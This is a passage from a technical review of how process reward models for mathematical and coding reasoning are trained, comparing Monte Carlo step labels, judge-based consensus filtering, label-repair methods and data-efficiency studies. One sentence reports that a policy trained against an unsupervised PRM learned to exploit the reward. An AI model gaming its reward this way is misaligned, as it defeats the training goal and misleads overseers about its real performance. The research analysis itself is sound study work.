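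PRM800K differs from the other sets in its problems and solutions as well as its labels, so more accurate labelling may not explain all of its 10-point lead over the judge labels. Its size is also uncertain. PRM800K contains about 75,000 solutions, but Zhang and colleagues report 264,000 samples without explaining how they got that number. If they counted partial solutions separately, the human-labelled set is even smaller relative to the others than it appears in the table.

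All of these results are about finding mistakes. When the same four PRMs picked the best of eight answers, they ranked in a different order and scored within 1.6 points of one another.

### Did more Monte Carlo data help?

Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 to 40.1 as evidence that Monte Carlo labelling still benefits from scale. But newer and stronger models wrote and completed the solutions in the larger set, so the gain could be due to either the extra data or the better models.

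Their own third Monte Carlo set suggests that scale had little to do with the 11-point difference. With 3 million samples, the PRM scored 40.2, only 0.1 points more than with 860,000. If doubling the data had added 11 points, more than tripling it again should have produced a noticeable gain.

The average stayed flat, but scores on individual benchmarks moved in opposite directions. With the larger set, F1 on GSM8K rose from 74.0 to 77.0, while MATH and OlympiadBench each lost 1.5 points. The share of correct solutions that the PRM accepted as correct fell from 41% to 28% on OlympiadBench and from 54% to 42% on Omni-MATH. Systematic error should produce this pattern, with more labels helping where the completer was competent and reinforcing its mistakes where it wasn't. However, the two sets came from somewhat different mixtures of models, so size may not be the only cause.

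### How consensus filtering works

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping only solutions on which both agreed:

1. Language models write several solutions to each problem, and a program splits each solution into steps.
2. Monte Carlo labelling, with eight continuations per step and hard labels, gives one verdict: the first step labelled wrong, or "no error" if there is none.
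3. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the problem and the solution without seeing the reference answer. It checks the steps in order and stops at the first error.
4. The team keeps the solution if both methods name the same step or if both find no error. Otherwise, it discards the whole solution.
5. In a flawed solution, every step before the error gets the label 1 and the error itself gets 0. The team drops all later steps.

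Agreement can make unreliable labels much more accurate. If the two methods are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, their mistakes are independent, and two wrong verdicts coincide with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)c}.$$

Suppose that Monte Carlo labelling is right for 50% of solutions and the judge for 70%, and that wrong verdicts are spread evenly over six possibilities. The two methods then agree on 37.5% of solutions and are right about 93% of those. These numbers are invented, but the real filter kept a similar share, 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions.

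The filter works less well when both methods favour the same wrong verdict. If half of each method's mistakes came from overlooking an error entirely, the accuracy in this example would fall to 89%. In the problem about Maria's eggs, Monte Carlo labelling finds no error, so the filter discards the solution if the judge catches the subtraction mistake. If the judge misses it too, the solution stays in the training set as an example of correct reasoning.

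Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are thus likely to be dropped from the training data or to keep a false label. Still, the 7B PRM that the team eventually released located the mistake in 53.9% of such solutions in ProcessBench, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. It had apparently learned to recognise these mistakes from other solutions.

### What filtering gained

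| Training data | Samples | F1, hard labels | F1, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | not reported |
| The same, after filtering | 350,000 | 46.3 | not reported |
| Monte Carlo | 3 million | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| The same, after filtering | 1.5 million | 66.5 | 49.3 |

Filtering the smaller set raised the score by 6.2 points, to just below the 46.5 that the judge's labels achieved on all 860,000 solutions. A team that already had the judge's labels would not have improved accuracy by filtering. The smaller set saves training time but not labeling work, because the team must label every solution by both methods before discarding any. If the solutions average seven steps, that takes about 48 million continuations in addition to the judge's labeling.

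Filtering helped the larger set far more than the smaller one. Increasing the filtered samples from 350,000 to 1.5 million raised F1 by 20 points, while increasing the unfiltered samples from 860,000 to 3 million raised it by 0.1. Liu and colleagues at Skywork similarly found that additional preference pairs helped much more after checking.

But the jump from 46.3 to 66.5 is suspiciously large for a fourfold increase in data, and the filter kept half of the larger set but only 40% of the smaller one. Both facts suggest that the two sets differed in composition. The released 7B PRM then scored 73.5, and a 72B version scored 78.3. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the 7B model's seven-point gain over the experiment with 1.5 million samples.

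### Hard labels, soft labels and the cut-off

Hard and soft labels gave the same score before filtering, but hard labels led by 17 points afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on how often a completer succeeds from it.

A simple explanation is that the filter checks where the first error is but doesn't adjust the success rates. If three of eight continuations succeed from a correct step on a difficult problem, and the judge also considers the step correct, the step passes the filter with a hard label of 1 but a soft label of 0.375. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore continues to learn that sound steps on hard problems are doubtful. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the team used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

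The team also varied the cut-off for a positive hard label on the 3 million unfiltered samples. A step counted as correct if its share of successful continuations exceeded a threshold, which they raised from 0 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8:

| Threshold | Successes needed out of eight | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.2 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 40.2 |
| 2/8 | 3 | 39.0 |
| 3/8 | 4 | 37.9 |
| 4/8 | 5 | 36.6 |
| 5/8 | 6 | 35.6 |
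| 6/8 | 7 | 33.6 |
| 7/8 | 8 | 29.5 |

The PRM was already rejecting most of the correct olympiad solutions, and stricter thresholds label even more correct steps as wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting a step if even one completion from it succeeds. This may not work for easy problems, where a capable completer can recover from almost any wrong step.

### Would a random subset have done as well?

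Zhang and colleagues don't report a PRM trained on a random subset of the same size as a filtered set. For the larger experiment, their other results largely make up for this. A random half of the 3 million samples would contain 1.5 million, and the unfiltered PRMs scored 40.1 with fewer samples than that and 40.2 with more. A random half therefore seems very unlikely to score close to the filtered PRM's 66.5.

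The missing control matters more for the smaller experiment. With 40% of the samples, the filtered set matched the performance of the judge-labelled set, but a random 40% of the judge-labelled samples might have done the same. If so, the apparent efficiency would only show that adding more judge-labelled samples had stopped helping before the set reached 860,000.

The most useful additional experiment would be to train on the judge's labels for all 3 million solutions. At 860,000 solutions, the judge's labels alone did as well as the consensus labels. These experiments don't show whether that would hold at 3 million, or whether agreement with Monte Carlo labelling accounts for much of the 66.5.

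### Is curation a form of distillation?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The judge in the filter has 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the 7B PRM, and the filter keeps only labels that the judge also gave. The objection is that the PRM improves through distillation from the judge, and that discarding bad labels contributes little. At the smaller size, the judge's labels and the consensus labels score equally, which fits this explanation.

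One reply is that the released 7B PRM outperformed the judge it learned from. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the judge to find errors in ProcessBench, it scored 61.2, compared with the PRM's 73.5. On Omni-MATH, the PRM located 55.2% of the errors and the judge 36.6%. The PRM's extra information could have come from the reference answers, which the Monte Carlo labels depend on and the judge never saw. The objection is weaker still for the 72B PRM, because the judge was no larger than that model. The 72B PRM's base model scored only 45.5 as a prompted judge, compared with 78.3 after PRM training.

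However, a PRM can outperform the prompted model behind it even when trained without reference answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained with no labels. The method starts from a language model's own judgements and optimises a joint score across solutions, whereas an ordinary prompted judge assesses each solution independently. The trained PRM beat the same base model used as a judge on all four parts of ProcessBench, by 8.5 to 13.3 points. The average gain was about 11 points, close to the Qwen PRM's 12-point lead over its judge, so the Qwen PRM's lead doesn't prove that the Monte Carlo labels added anything.

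On newer problems, the 72B PRM's lead over the judge depends on the task and the measure. When Pandit and colleagues tested both models on *Hard2Verify*, the PRM had an F1 of 37.3 at finding the first error and the judge had 16.4. When marking every step, the models had closer F1 scores, 35.5 for the PRM and 26.4 for the judge, and almost equal balanced accuracies.

Part of the gain is probably distillation. This hardly matters to a team with access to a stronger model, since the PRM improves either way, but it does matter to a developer whose best model has no stronger judge to learn from. The 72B result is the most relevant one for that developer, and it is encouraging. Smaller judges would test the distillation objection more directly, and Xie and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter judge to correct Monte Carlo labels from a completer of the same size.

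### Code and software agents

Software seems a good place to repeat the comparison because test suites can label attempts automatically. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for software agents, which fix problems in real code repositories by editing files and running commands over many turns. The verifier reads the record of an entire attempt and gives it one score. Its training labels record whether the final code passed the tests, so this is evidence about whole answers, not steps.

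A verifier trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could make worse choices when given more candidates. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a failed attempt with an inflated score, and a single one can lead the verifier to choose wrongly. Results improved up to about 25,000 training attempts and then began to flatten, with little further gain at 100,000.

The scores themselves kept getting more reliable. Shum and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a verifier's confidence and the actual success rate. It fell from 0.481 with 500 training attempts to about a seventh of that with 100,000. More data was therefore still worth collecting or not depending on whether a user needed a trustworthy probability or only a ranking.

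They also compared sources. The table shows the percentage of 500 test tasks solved when the verifier chose among 32 attempts by each of two agents:

| Training source | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| SWE-Gym | 58.8 | 71.4 |
| SWE-smith | 58.4 | 70.0 |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 59.6 | 71.4 |
| All three | 61.2 | 71.8 |

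Training on SWE-rebench alone worked as well as training on all three sources together, and adding only SWE-smith to it slightly lowered both scores. The two weaker sources did better together than separately. One percentage point is five tasks, so most of these differences could be noise. Shum and colleagues suggest that SWE-rebench has the best data, but they didn't compare checked and unchecked labels from the same source.

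A further experiment held the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. For the smaller agent, calibration error was 0.080 with two successes per failure and 0.349 with one success per eight failures. The share of tasks solved changed much less, from 62.0% to 60.2%. Training mostly on failures biases a verifier toward predicting failure, which distorts its probabilities more than its ranking.

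Related work on code doesn't isolate label quality either. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model improved code-writing models by 0.6 to 2.2 points more than rewards from running tests did on two synthetic datasets. The paper credits both preference pairs built from verified problems and changes to the way it extracts code and shapes the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which concerns agents and not verifiers, notes that SWE-rebench V2 left a comparison of filtered and unfiltered training to future work. It also warns that even random rewards can raise some models' maths accuracy, so an improvement over the base model doesn't show that the labels are right.

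### Step labels outside mathematics

Monte Carlo labelling is much harder to use with software agents, because each continuation requires rerunning the agent from the middle of its work. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) concludes that the effect of a single step can't be measured with a feasible amount of replay. Producing a large noisy set and then filtering it, as the Qwen team did, may therefore not be an option for these agents.

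Using LLM judges to label steps avoids the replays. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, used one large model for a first pass over the steps and another to assign the final labels. The labels were 86% accurate in 100 manual checks, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, a PRM trained on filtered step labels classified 77.1% of steps correctly on a separate human-verified set. Based on the published precision and recall, approving every step would have scored about 57%.

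In biology, *DC-W2S* (2026) extends consensus to several weak labellers. It rates each step label as one minus the variance of the labellers' yes-or-no votes. Four identical votes give a rating of 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.81 and an even split gives 0.75. The method also checks whether the labellers judge similar steps consistently, and uses both measures to decide how much to rely on each label in training. The second check could catch isolated mistakes, but a mistake that all the labellers make on all similar steps would pass both.

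Formal planning problems avoid the trade-off between size and quality because a program can determine exactly whether each step is valid. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates step labels from such problems and reports that adding these precise labels to existing training data made PRMs more accurate, including outside mathematics.

### Do prompted models now beat trained PRMs?

On hard problems, the best prompted models find errors much better than the Qwen PRMs do. Pandit and colleagues tested both kinds of verifier on *Hard2Verify*:

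| Verifier | Use | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Prompted | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained PRM | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained PRM | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 16.4 |

These results don't show that PRM training has become useless. The PRMs started from 2024 models and were trained on problems with known final answers, while most of *Hard2Verify* consists of open-ended proof problems. A prompted reasoning model also writes a long analysis before its verdict, whereas a PRM produces only a score for each step and needs much less compute. A fairer comparison would use a PRM built from a newer model, with a newer judge in the filter.

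A better judge may weaken the case for filtering, though. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct missed so many errors that checking its labels against Monte Carlo labels was valuable. With a judge as good as GPT-5, fewer labels would be wrong, so discarding more than half of the solutions could waste good data.

Prompting a single model to pick answers isn't reliably better than using a trained verifier. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave several selectors the same 12 candidate answers per problem. A model scoring its own candidates chose correctly on 93.2% of MATH-500 problems and 26.3% of GPQA questions. The 72B Qwen PRM, a trained verifier, reached 94.6% and 32.3%.

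A panel of four models did better than either, with 96.6% and 35.9%. Each model solved the problem independently rather than scoring the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined the choice. Liu attributes the gain to the models making different mistakes, so that they rarely agree on the same wrong answer. But having several strong models solve each problem takes far more compute than scoring existing solutions, and it doesn't identify the wrong step in any of those solutions.

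## Can noisy step labels be repaired instead of thrown away?

Many noisy step labels can be repaired. In two studies, PRMs trained on repaired Monte Carlo labels found mistakes about as well as a PRM trained on human labels, without using a judge larger than 7 billion parameters. Their scores also kept rising as the training sets grew. But the repairs work best on problems the completer can already solve. On olympiad problems, these PRMs still reject 38% to 55% of correct solutions.

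### Judging a step by the completer's usual success rate

A completer's success rate from a given step depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the step. SCAN, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, corrects for difficulty by comparing this rate with the completer's success rate on the whole problem:

1. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. The share with the right answer, $s$, is its success rate on that problem.
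2. If $s$ is high, solutions with the right answer go straight into the training set with every step marked correct.
3. For the same problems, the model also labels its failed solutions. It runs eight continuations from each step and stops at the first step from which none succeeds.
4. That step gets the label 0. The two steps before it get a softened label, and all earlier steps get 1.

SCAN skips problems that the completer rarely solves, because Monte Carlo labels on those tend to place the error too early. If $c_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that succeed and $t^*$ is the first step with no successes, the label for each step up to $t^*$ is

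$$\hat y_t=\begin{cases}\min(c_t/s,\;1) & \text{if } t^*-t\le d\\ 1 & \text{if } t^*-t>d,\end{cases}$$

with $d=2$ in the main experiments. Suppose the completer solves a problem in 48 of 64 attempts, so $s=0.75$, and labels a failed solution whose real mistake is in step 5:

| Step | Successes out of eight | Hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
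| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 / 0.75 = 1 |
| 5 (the mistake) | 3 | 1 | 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The completer sometimes repairs the mistake in step 5, so the hard label trains the PRM to treat that step as correct. The SCAN label of 0.5 is still wrong, but it does much less harm. Step 4 left the completer's chances of success unchanged, so the division restores its full credit. An ordinary soft label would have given it 0.75.

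Ding and colleagues soften only the labels near the detected error because a late detection usually comes only a step or two after the true error. In their tests, $d=2$ worked better than using all hard labels or all soft labels.

### What SCAN gained

For the smaller dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote and labelled 101,000 samples from the 7,500 MATH training problems. The larger one adds samples from two other models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for a total of 197,000. Ding and colleagues trained a 7B PRM on each and tested it on ProcessBench:

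| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 101,000 samples | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, 197,000 samples | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The paper describes this as a rise from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained 7B model prompted to act as a judge, so the 39-point gain combines the effects of PRM training and the repair. The appendix has a fairer comparison between two PRMs, both trained on 100,000 samples and also using labels from a 32B judge. The PRM without SCAN's repairs scored 52.5, and the one with them scored 60.8. An 8-point gain is still large, especially as the judge had probably already dealt with some of the bad labels.

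The team also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that softening the labels near the error and dividing by the success rate each improved the PRM. With the training set held at 30,000 samples, estimating the success rate from 128 solutions instead of 64 also improved it.

On ProcessBench, SCAN cut the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer. Some of this drop probably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than repairing labels. Ding and colleagues also don't explain how they counted softened labels, which are neither right nor wrong.

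According to the abstract, SCAN uses 6% of the compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. A reduction of about that size is plausible because the completer can be very small and successful solutions need no continuations, which would otherwise number 80 for a ten-step solution. However, SCAN generates 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems before labelling begins, so the percentage depends on whether it includes those 960,000 solutions. Both datasets together took 374.5 GPU-hours.

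SCAN can't repair a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. If the completer usually solves the problem about Maria's eggs, the solution with the subtraction error enters the training set with all three steps marked correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) also assume that every step is correct if the final answer is right. In failed solutions, they look first at the steps where the uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution jumps most, then use continuations to check whether the error is there.

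The trained PRM also handles calculation errors better than other kinds. In a check of 60 ProcessBench samples, it handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual misunderstandings.

### Discounting successes that depend on a correction

Xie and colleagues use a 7B model to judge whether each successful continuation reached the right answer by correcting the step under test. The model is given the problem, the steps so far and the continuation. If the continuation did correct the step, it is counted as a failure instead of a success. For the solution that listed 481 as prime, this would apply to a continuation that corrects this to 481 = 13 × 37 and goes on to the right answer. If every successful continuation is of this kind, the step's hard label changes from 1 to 0.

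This is easier than finding a mistake unaided, because the continuation often points it out. That may be why a 14B judge did little better than the 7B one. But the method needs many more judge calls than consensus filtering, which has the judge read each solution once. The dataset has 128,000 solutions, with about a million steps in total and eight continuations per step, so there could be several million successful continuations to read.

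The judge improved the labels only modestly. On human-labelled steps from PRM800K, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer that labelled the training set. Final accuracy was between 67% and 71% across all combinations of completer and judge, so roughly three labels in ten were still wrong.

The team then retrains the PRM in rounds, using its own scores to revise the labels. If $r$ is the PRM's score for a step and $y$ is the current label, the new label is

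$$y_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y|>\delta\\ y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\delta$ is 0.3 in the first round of revision, 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the last. If a step has a label of 1 and the PRM scores it 0.4, the difference is 0.6 and the label becomes 0.4. A step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.75 keeps its label in the first round but would lose it in the next.

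Xie and colleagues trained 7B PRMs at each stage on the same 128,000 solutions. The table gives unweighted averages over the four parts of ProcessBench:

| Labels | First errors found | Correct solutions accepted | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo | 20.1% | 71.3% | 30.4 |
| After the judge's corrections | 35.2% | 72.5% | 44.3 |
| After three rounds of revision | 47.4% | 74.3% | 57.4 |

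Each stage added about 13 or 14 points. The accuracies published for the middle PRM imply an F1 nearer 47, so the judge may account for a little more of the gain. The same stages raised a 1.5B PRM from 26.0 to 32.4 and then to 39.0.

Raising label accuracy by less than 3 points produced a surprisingly large gain in F1. The judge removes one systematic error, positive labels on mistakes that the completer can repair, and the PRM then finds far more mistakes. We would expect this if the direction of label errors matters more than their number.

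In best-of-8 selection with answers from a 14B model, the PRM trained on raw labels averaged 71.5%, and the one trained on fully repaired labels averaged 75.9%. Majority voting reached 75.8%, so repair only brought the PRM from below majority voting to about the same level.

### Does a model that corrects its own labels entrench its errors?

Revision by a PRM can leave wrong labels in place, because it changes only the labels that differ from the PRM's own scores. If the completer fails to solve olympiad problems from correct steps, the PRM can learn to give those steps low scores. Its scores then match the wrong labels, and no round of revision will change them. After the last revision, every label is within 0.1 of the score from the PRM that revised it, whether or not that score was right.

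Xie and colleagues' results show signs of this. They say that retraining mainly fixes correct steps with negative labels. If so, the PRM should accept more correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, it accepted 60.1% with raw labels, 61.2% after the judge's corrections and 60.5% after retraining. Acceptance on Omni-MATH rose by 6 points during retraining, but most of the overall gain came from finding errors.

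SCAN has a similar weakness, although it doesn't use the PRM's own scores. The PRM trained on SCAN's larger dataset accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87.3%. The repair improved the labels on problems the completer could solve, but those labels contain little information about correct work on harder problems.

The gain from retraining could also come partly from the extra pass through the data that the PRM gets in each round. Xie and colleagues don't report a PRM that made the same number of passes over unrevised labels. Extra passes alone probably don't explain the gain, since Ding and colleagues found that they led to rapid overfitting on synthetic labels.

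Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested self-labelling more directly in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained one PRM on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and another on the same labels plus its own confident predictions for further solutions. In best-of-N selection, the self-labelling PRM averaged 66.1%, against 69.1% for the PRM trained only on human labels. For four of the six models that wrote the answers, the self-labelling PRM's picks scored at most 0.2 points higher than a single random answer.

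The self-labelled data helped in other uses. When the PRMs guided a search on MATH-500, the one trained with self-labelled data scored about 5 points higher on average than the one trained only on human labels. When they supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, it led to 61.8% accuracy, compared with 59.0%. But neither PRM was worth using there, because ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only a correct final answer, reached 63.0%.

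*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes another way self-training can fail. The score that guides training could become misleadingly high when every solution in a batch received the same label regardless of where the errors were, so the method needed a correction. With that correction, the PRM was a more robust reward than one trained on human labels for the same solutions. The model trained with it still learned to exploit the reward, but less often and usually less severely. Self-generated labels can therefore work in reinforcement learning, though Xie and colleagues didn't test their own labels that way and trained no PRM above 7 billion parameters.

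### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes how strongly the PRM must fit them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, discard Math-Shepherd's step labels and start from even cruder ones. They mark every step correct if the final answer is right and every step wrong if it isn't. For each step, the PRM then divides its probability between "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for uncertain cases. For a step labelled correct, the loss is

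$$-\log(p_{\text{right}}+\beta\,p_{\text{buffer}}),$$

where $\beta$ is 1 with probability $p_{\text{buffer}}$ and 0 otherwise. If the PRM gives 0.3 to "right" and 0.5 to "buffer", the loss is 0.22 when the buffer counts and 1.20 when it doesn't. The randomness stops the PRM from putting everything in the buffer and learning nothing. The last step has no buffer and three times the usual weight, because its label is the most trustworthy.

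This PRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Most of the gain seems to come from identifying a few reliable labels and giving them more weight, with less from the buffer that absorbs noise in the rest. With 20% of the data, Sun and colleagues' PRM scored 28.5 with neither method, 34.3 with the buffer alone and 49.1 with both. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the same buffer in a verifier that picks among finished solutions.

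Some methods address the sampling noise in Monte Carlo labels. A step with a true success rate of 25% will produce two to six successes in 16 continuations about 86% of the time, yet a soft label treats the observed share as exact. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) instead trains a PRM to predict a range of plausible success rates, which is wider when the PRM is less certain. The loss depends on how likely the observed count is under that range.

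On problems that combine text and images, the method improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points across four base models. Part of the gain comes from a selection rule that penalises solutions with many uncertain steps. F1 for detecting wrong steps changed by −0.6 to +1.2 points, so the method hardly affected the systematic errors. This is unsurprising, because when a completer repairs the same mistake in 12 of 16 attempts, those successes are strong evidence for the wrong label.

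*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two parts of a PRM's error. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution, $q_1$ the completer's true success rate from there, and $q_2$ that of the model whose work the PRM later has to score. Then

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

Better training can shrink $r-q_1$, but $q_1-q_2$ remains even if the PRM predicts the completer perfectly. This gap can be large when one model is much stronger than the other.

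Gan and colleagues avoid giving every step the solution's final label. Their PRM estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that step $t$ breaks sound reasoning and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

Human labels train $p_t$ at individual steps, and the correctness of the final answer trains its value at the end. If a later step corrects an early mistake, the PRM can mark the early step as wrong and still fit the correct final answer. The example of Maria's eggs remains a problem because the last step reaches 6 without correcting anything, so the final label would train the PRM to predict a correction that didn't happen. To reduce such cases, the team used answers that an LLM judge had already filtered.

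This PRM scored 65.8 on ProcessBench. Training on the human step labels alone gave 58.3, and training on final-answer labels alone gave 56.2. When the team stopped the final label from influencing earlier steps, the score fell to 61.8. In reinforcement learning, the full method reached 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for rewarding only final answers.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that precise labels are critical when the loss is computed on single steps, and instead trains its PRM by contrasting steps with one another.

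### More data after repair

Repairing labels seems to restore some of the benefit of adding data. Ding and colleagues tracked their PRMs' scores through a single pass over the training set, so later scores also reflect more data. The PRM trained on raw labels soon began to overfit the wrong ones, while the score of the PRM trained on repaired labels kept rising.

Xie and colleagues trained PRMs on between 16,000 and 128,000 solutions with repaired labels. F1 rose from 57.2 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 44.6 to 64.6 on MATH, roughly 7 points per doubling of the data. On Omni-MATH it rose from 34.1 to 42.8, about 3 points per doubling. (They give the final Omni-MATH score as 57.4 in the text, but that is the average over all four parts.) They don't show the same curve for raw labels, and a PRM trained on only 16,000 solutions might improve with more data of almost any kind. Together with the curves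 from Ding and colleagues, though, the results suggest that repair makes additional data more useful.

Performance does not always rise steadily as a repair method gets more data. When Sun and colleagues increased their training data from 20% to 100% in equal steps, F1 went from 49.1 to 41.7, 44.3, 46.4 and 53.0. Much of this variation reflects how lenient each PRM was. The PRM trained on 60% of the data accepted 89.4% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 40.4% for the one trained on 80%. Because results can vary this much, comparing only two data sizes gives weak evidence about the value of more data.

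Ding's and Xie's step-by-step repairs also remain untested at the scale where adding raw labels stopped helping. Their training sets have fewer than 200,000 samples, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw no gain between 860,000 and 3 million. Xie and colleagues' model still trails the Qwen PRM, which scored 73.5, and they attribute the gap largely to that PRM's bigger training set. But the Qwen PRM also learned from a 72B judge, so more data alone may not close the gap.

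More repaired labels from the same completers may not help much on hard problems. When Ding and colleagues nearly doubled their dataset, F1 rose by 7.1 points on GSM8K but by only 0.7 on OlympiadBench, and it fell by 2.3 on Omni-MATH. All three of their completers were small, and a stronger one might label the harder problems more reliably.

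## How few step-labelled solutions are enough?

A PRM that only outputs scores can learn about as much from a tenth to a quarter of a large Monte Carlo dataset as from all of it, if the subset has the right mix of solutions. Reasoning models that write out their checks need far less data, and two studies got strong results with 1,000 and 3,200 examples. In the first case, choosing solutions by their Monte Carlo scores shortens training but saves no labelling, because every step needs a score first.

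### Half a million solutions, mostly redundant

The most detailed study is *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, from February 2026. Multimodal PRMs score solutions to problems that combine text and images. The team trained them on VisualPRM400K-v1.1, a public set of 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, drawn from 38 sources. Each step has a success rate from 16 continuations, and its hard label is positive if at least one of them succeeds. The team tested the models on VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps labelled by people. Its F1 score measures judgements of individual steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

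Most of the benefit came from very little data. The model InternVL2.5-8B scored 52.3 before training, 63.3 after training on a random 5% of the solutions and 65.1 after training on all of them. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, levelled off later, scoring 53.5 with 5% of the solutions, 64.4 with 25% and 65.6 with all of them.

Smaller subsets also mean fewer training updates, so the team trained InternVL on a random quarter of the data for four passes, matching the number of updates in one pass through the full set. Training on the full set still gave moderately better results, and the model trained on the repeated quarter began to overfit.

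The redundancy is probably partly due to how few steps the completer labelled wrong. Only 3.57% of the training steps have a negative label, whereas people marked 28.5% of the benchmark's steps as wrong. The benchmark's solutions come from different models and problems, which may explain some of the gap, but the labelling rule is also very lenient because it accepts a step after one success in 16. Adding another random solution therefore mostly adds more steps labelled correct.

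### Which quarter to keep

The team used InternVL to compare three ways of choosing a quarter of the data. The first chose solutions at random. The second took the solutions with the lowest average success rates in each source. The third took mixed solutions, which contain both positive and negative labels, and filled the remaining places at random.

| | All data | Random quarter | Lowest success rates | Mixed solutions first |
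|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 565,096 | 141,288 | 141,210 | 141,253 |
| Steps | 3,174,394 | 794,756 | 796,940 | 795,752 |
| Steps labelled wrong | 3.57% | 3.61% | 12.57% | 11.02% |
| Average success rate | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.601 | 0.716 |
| F1 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.7 |

Both deliberate choices beat the random draw, and both contain most of the dataset's rare negative labels. The quarter with the lowest success rates holds about 88% of them, and the mixed quarter about 77%. Most solutions in the mixed quarter are not mixed, since only 7.67% of all solutions are.

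The team attributes the mixed quarter's lead to its more reliable positive labels, since many positives in the low-scoring quarter are based on only a few successes. That is plausible, but the lead is only half a point. Random subsets of 5% to 35% of the data differed by up to 0.7 points in no consistent order, so the gap could be chance.

### The Balanced-Information Score

The team then combined the two criteria in one number. If $p$ is the share of a solution's steps with a positive label and $R$ is the average success rate of those positive steps, the score is

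$$\text{BIS}=\big(p(1-p)+\alpha\big)R,$$

with $\alpha=0.05$ in the main experiments. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the steps are positive. The constant $\alpha$ keeps solutions with only one kind of label from scoring zero, and $R$ is set to 1 if no step is positive.

Two invented solutions have six steps each, with 16 continuations from each step. In the first solution, 15, 14 and 13 continuations succeed from the first three steps, and none succeed from the last three. Then $p=0.5$ and $R=0.875$, so the score is $0.30\times0.875=0.26$. In the second, 3, 2 and 1 continuations succeed from the first three steps, and none succeed from the last three. The hard labels are identical, but $R$ is 0.125 and the score is 0.04. A solution whose continuations always succeed scores 0.05, so it ranks above the second solution.

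The first solution probably has better negative labels too. A fall from 13 successes to none suggests a real mistake, while a fall from one to none may only mean that the problem is hard. The formula does not measure the quality of negative labels directly, but $R$ favours problems where they are more reliable.

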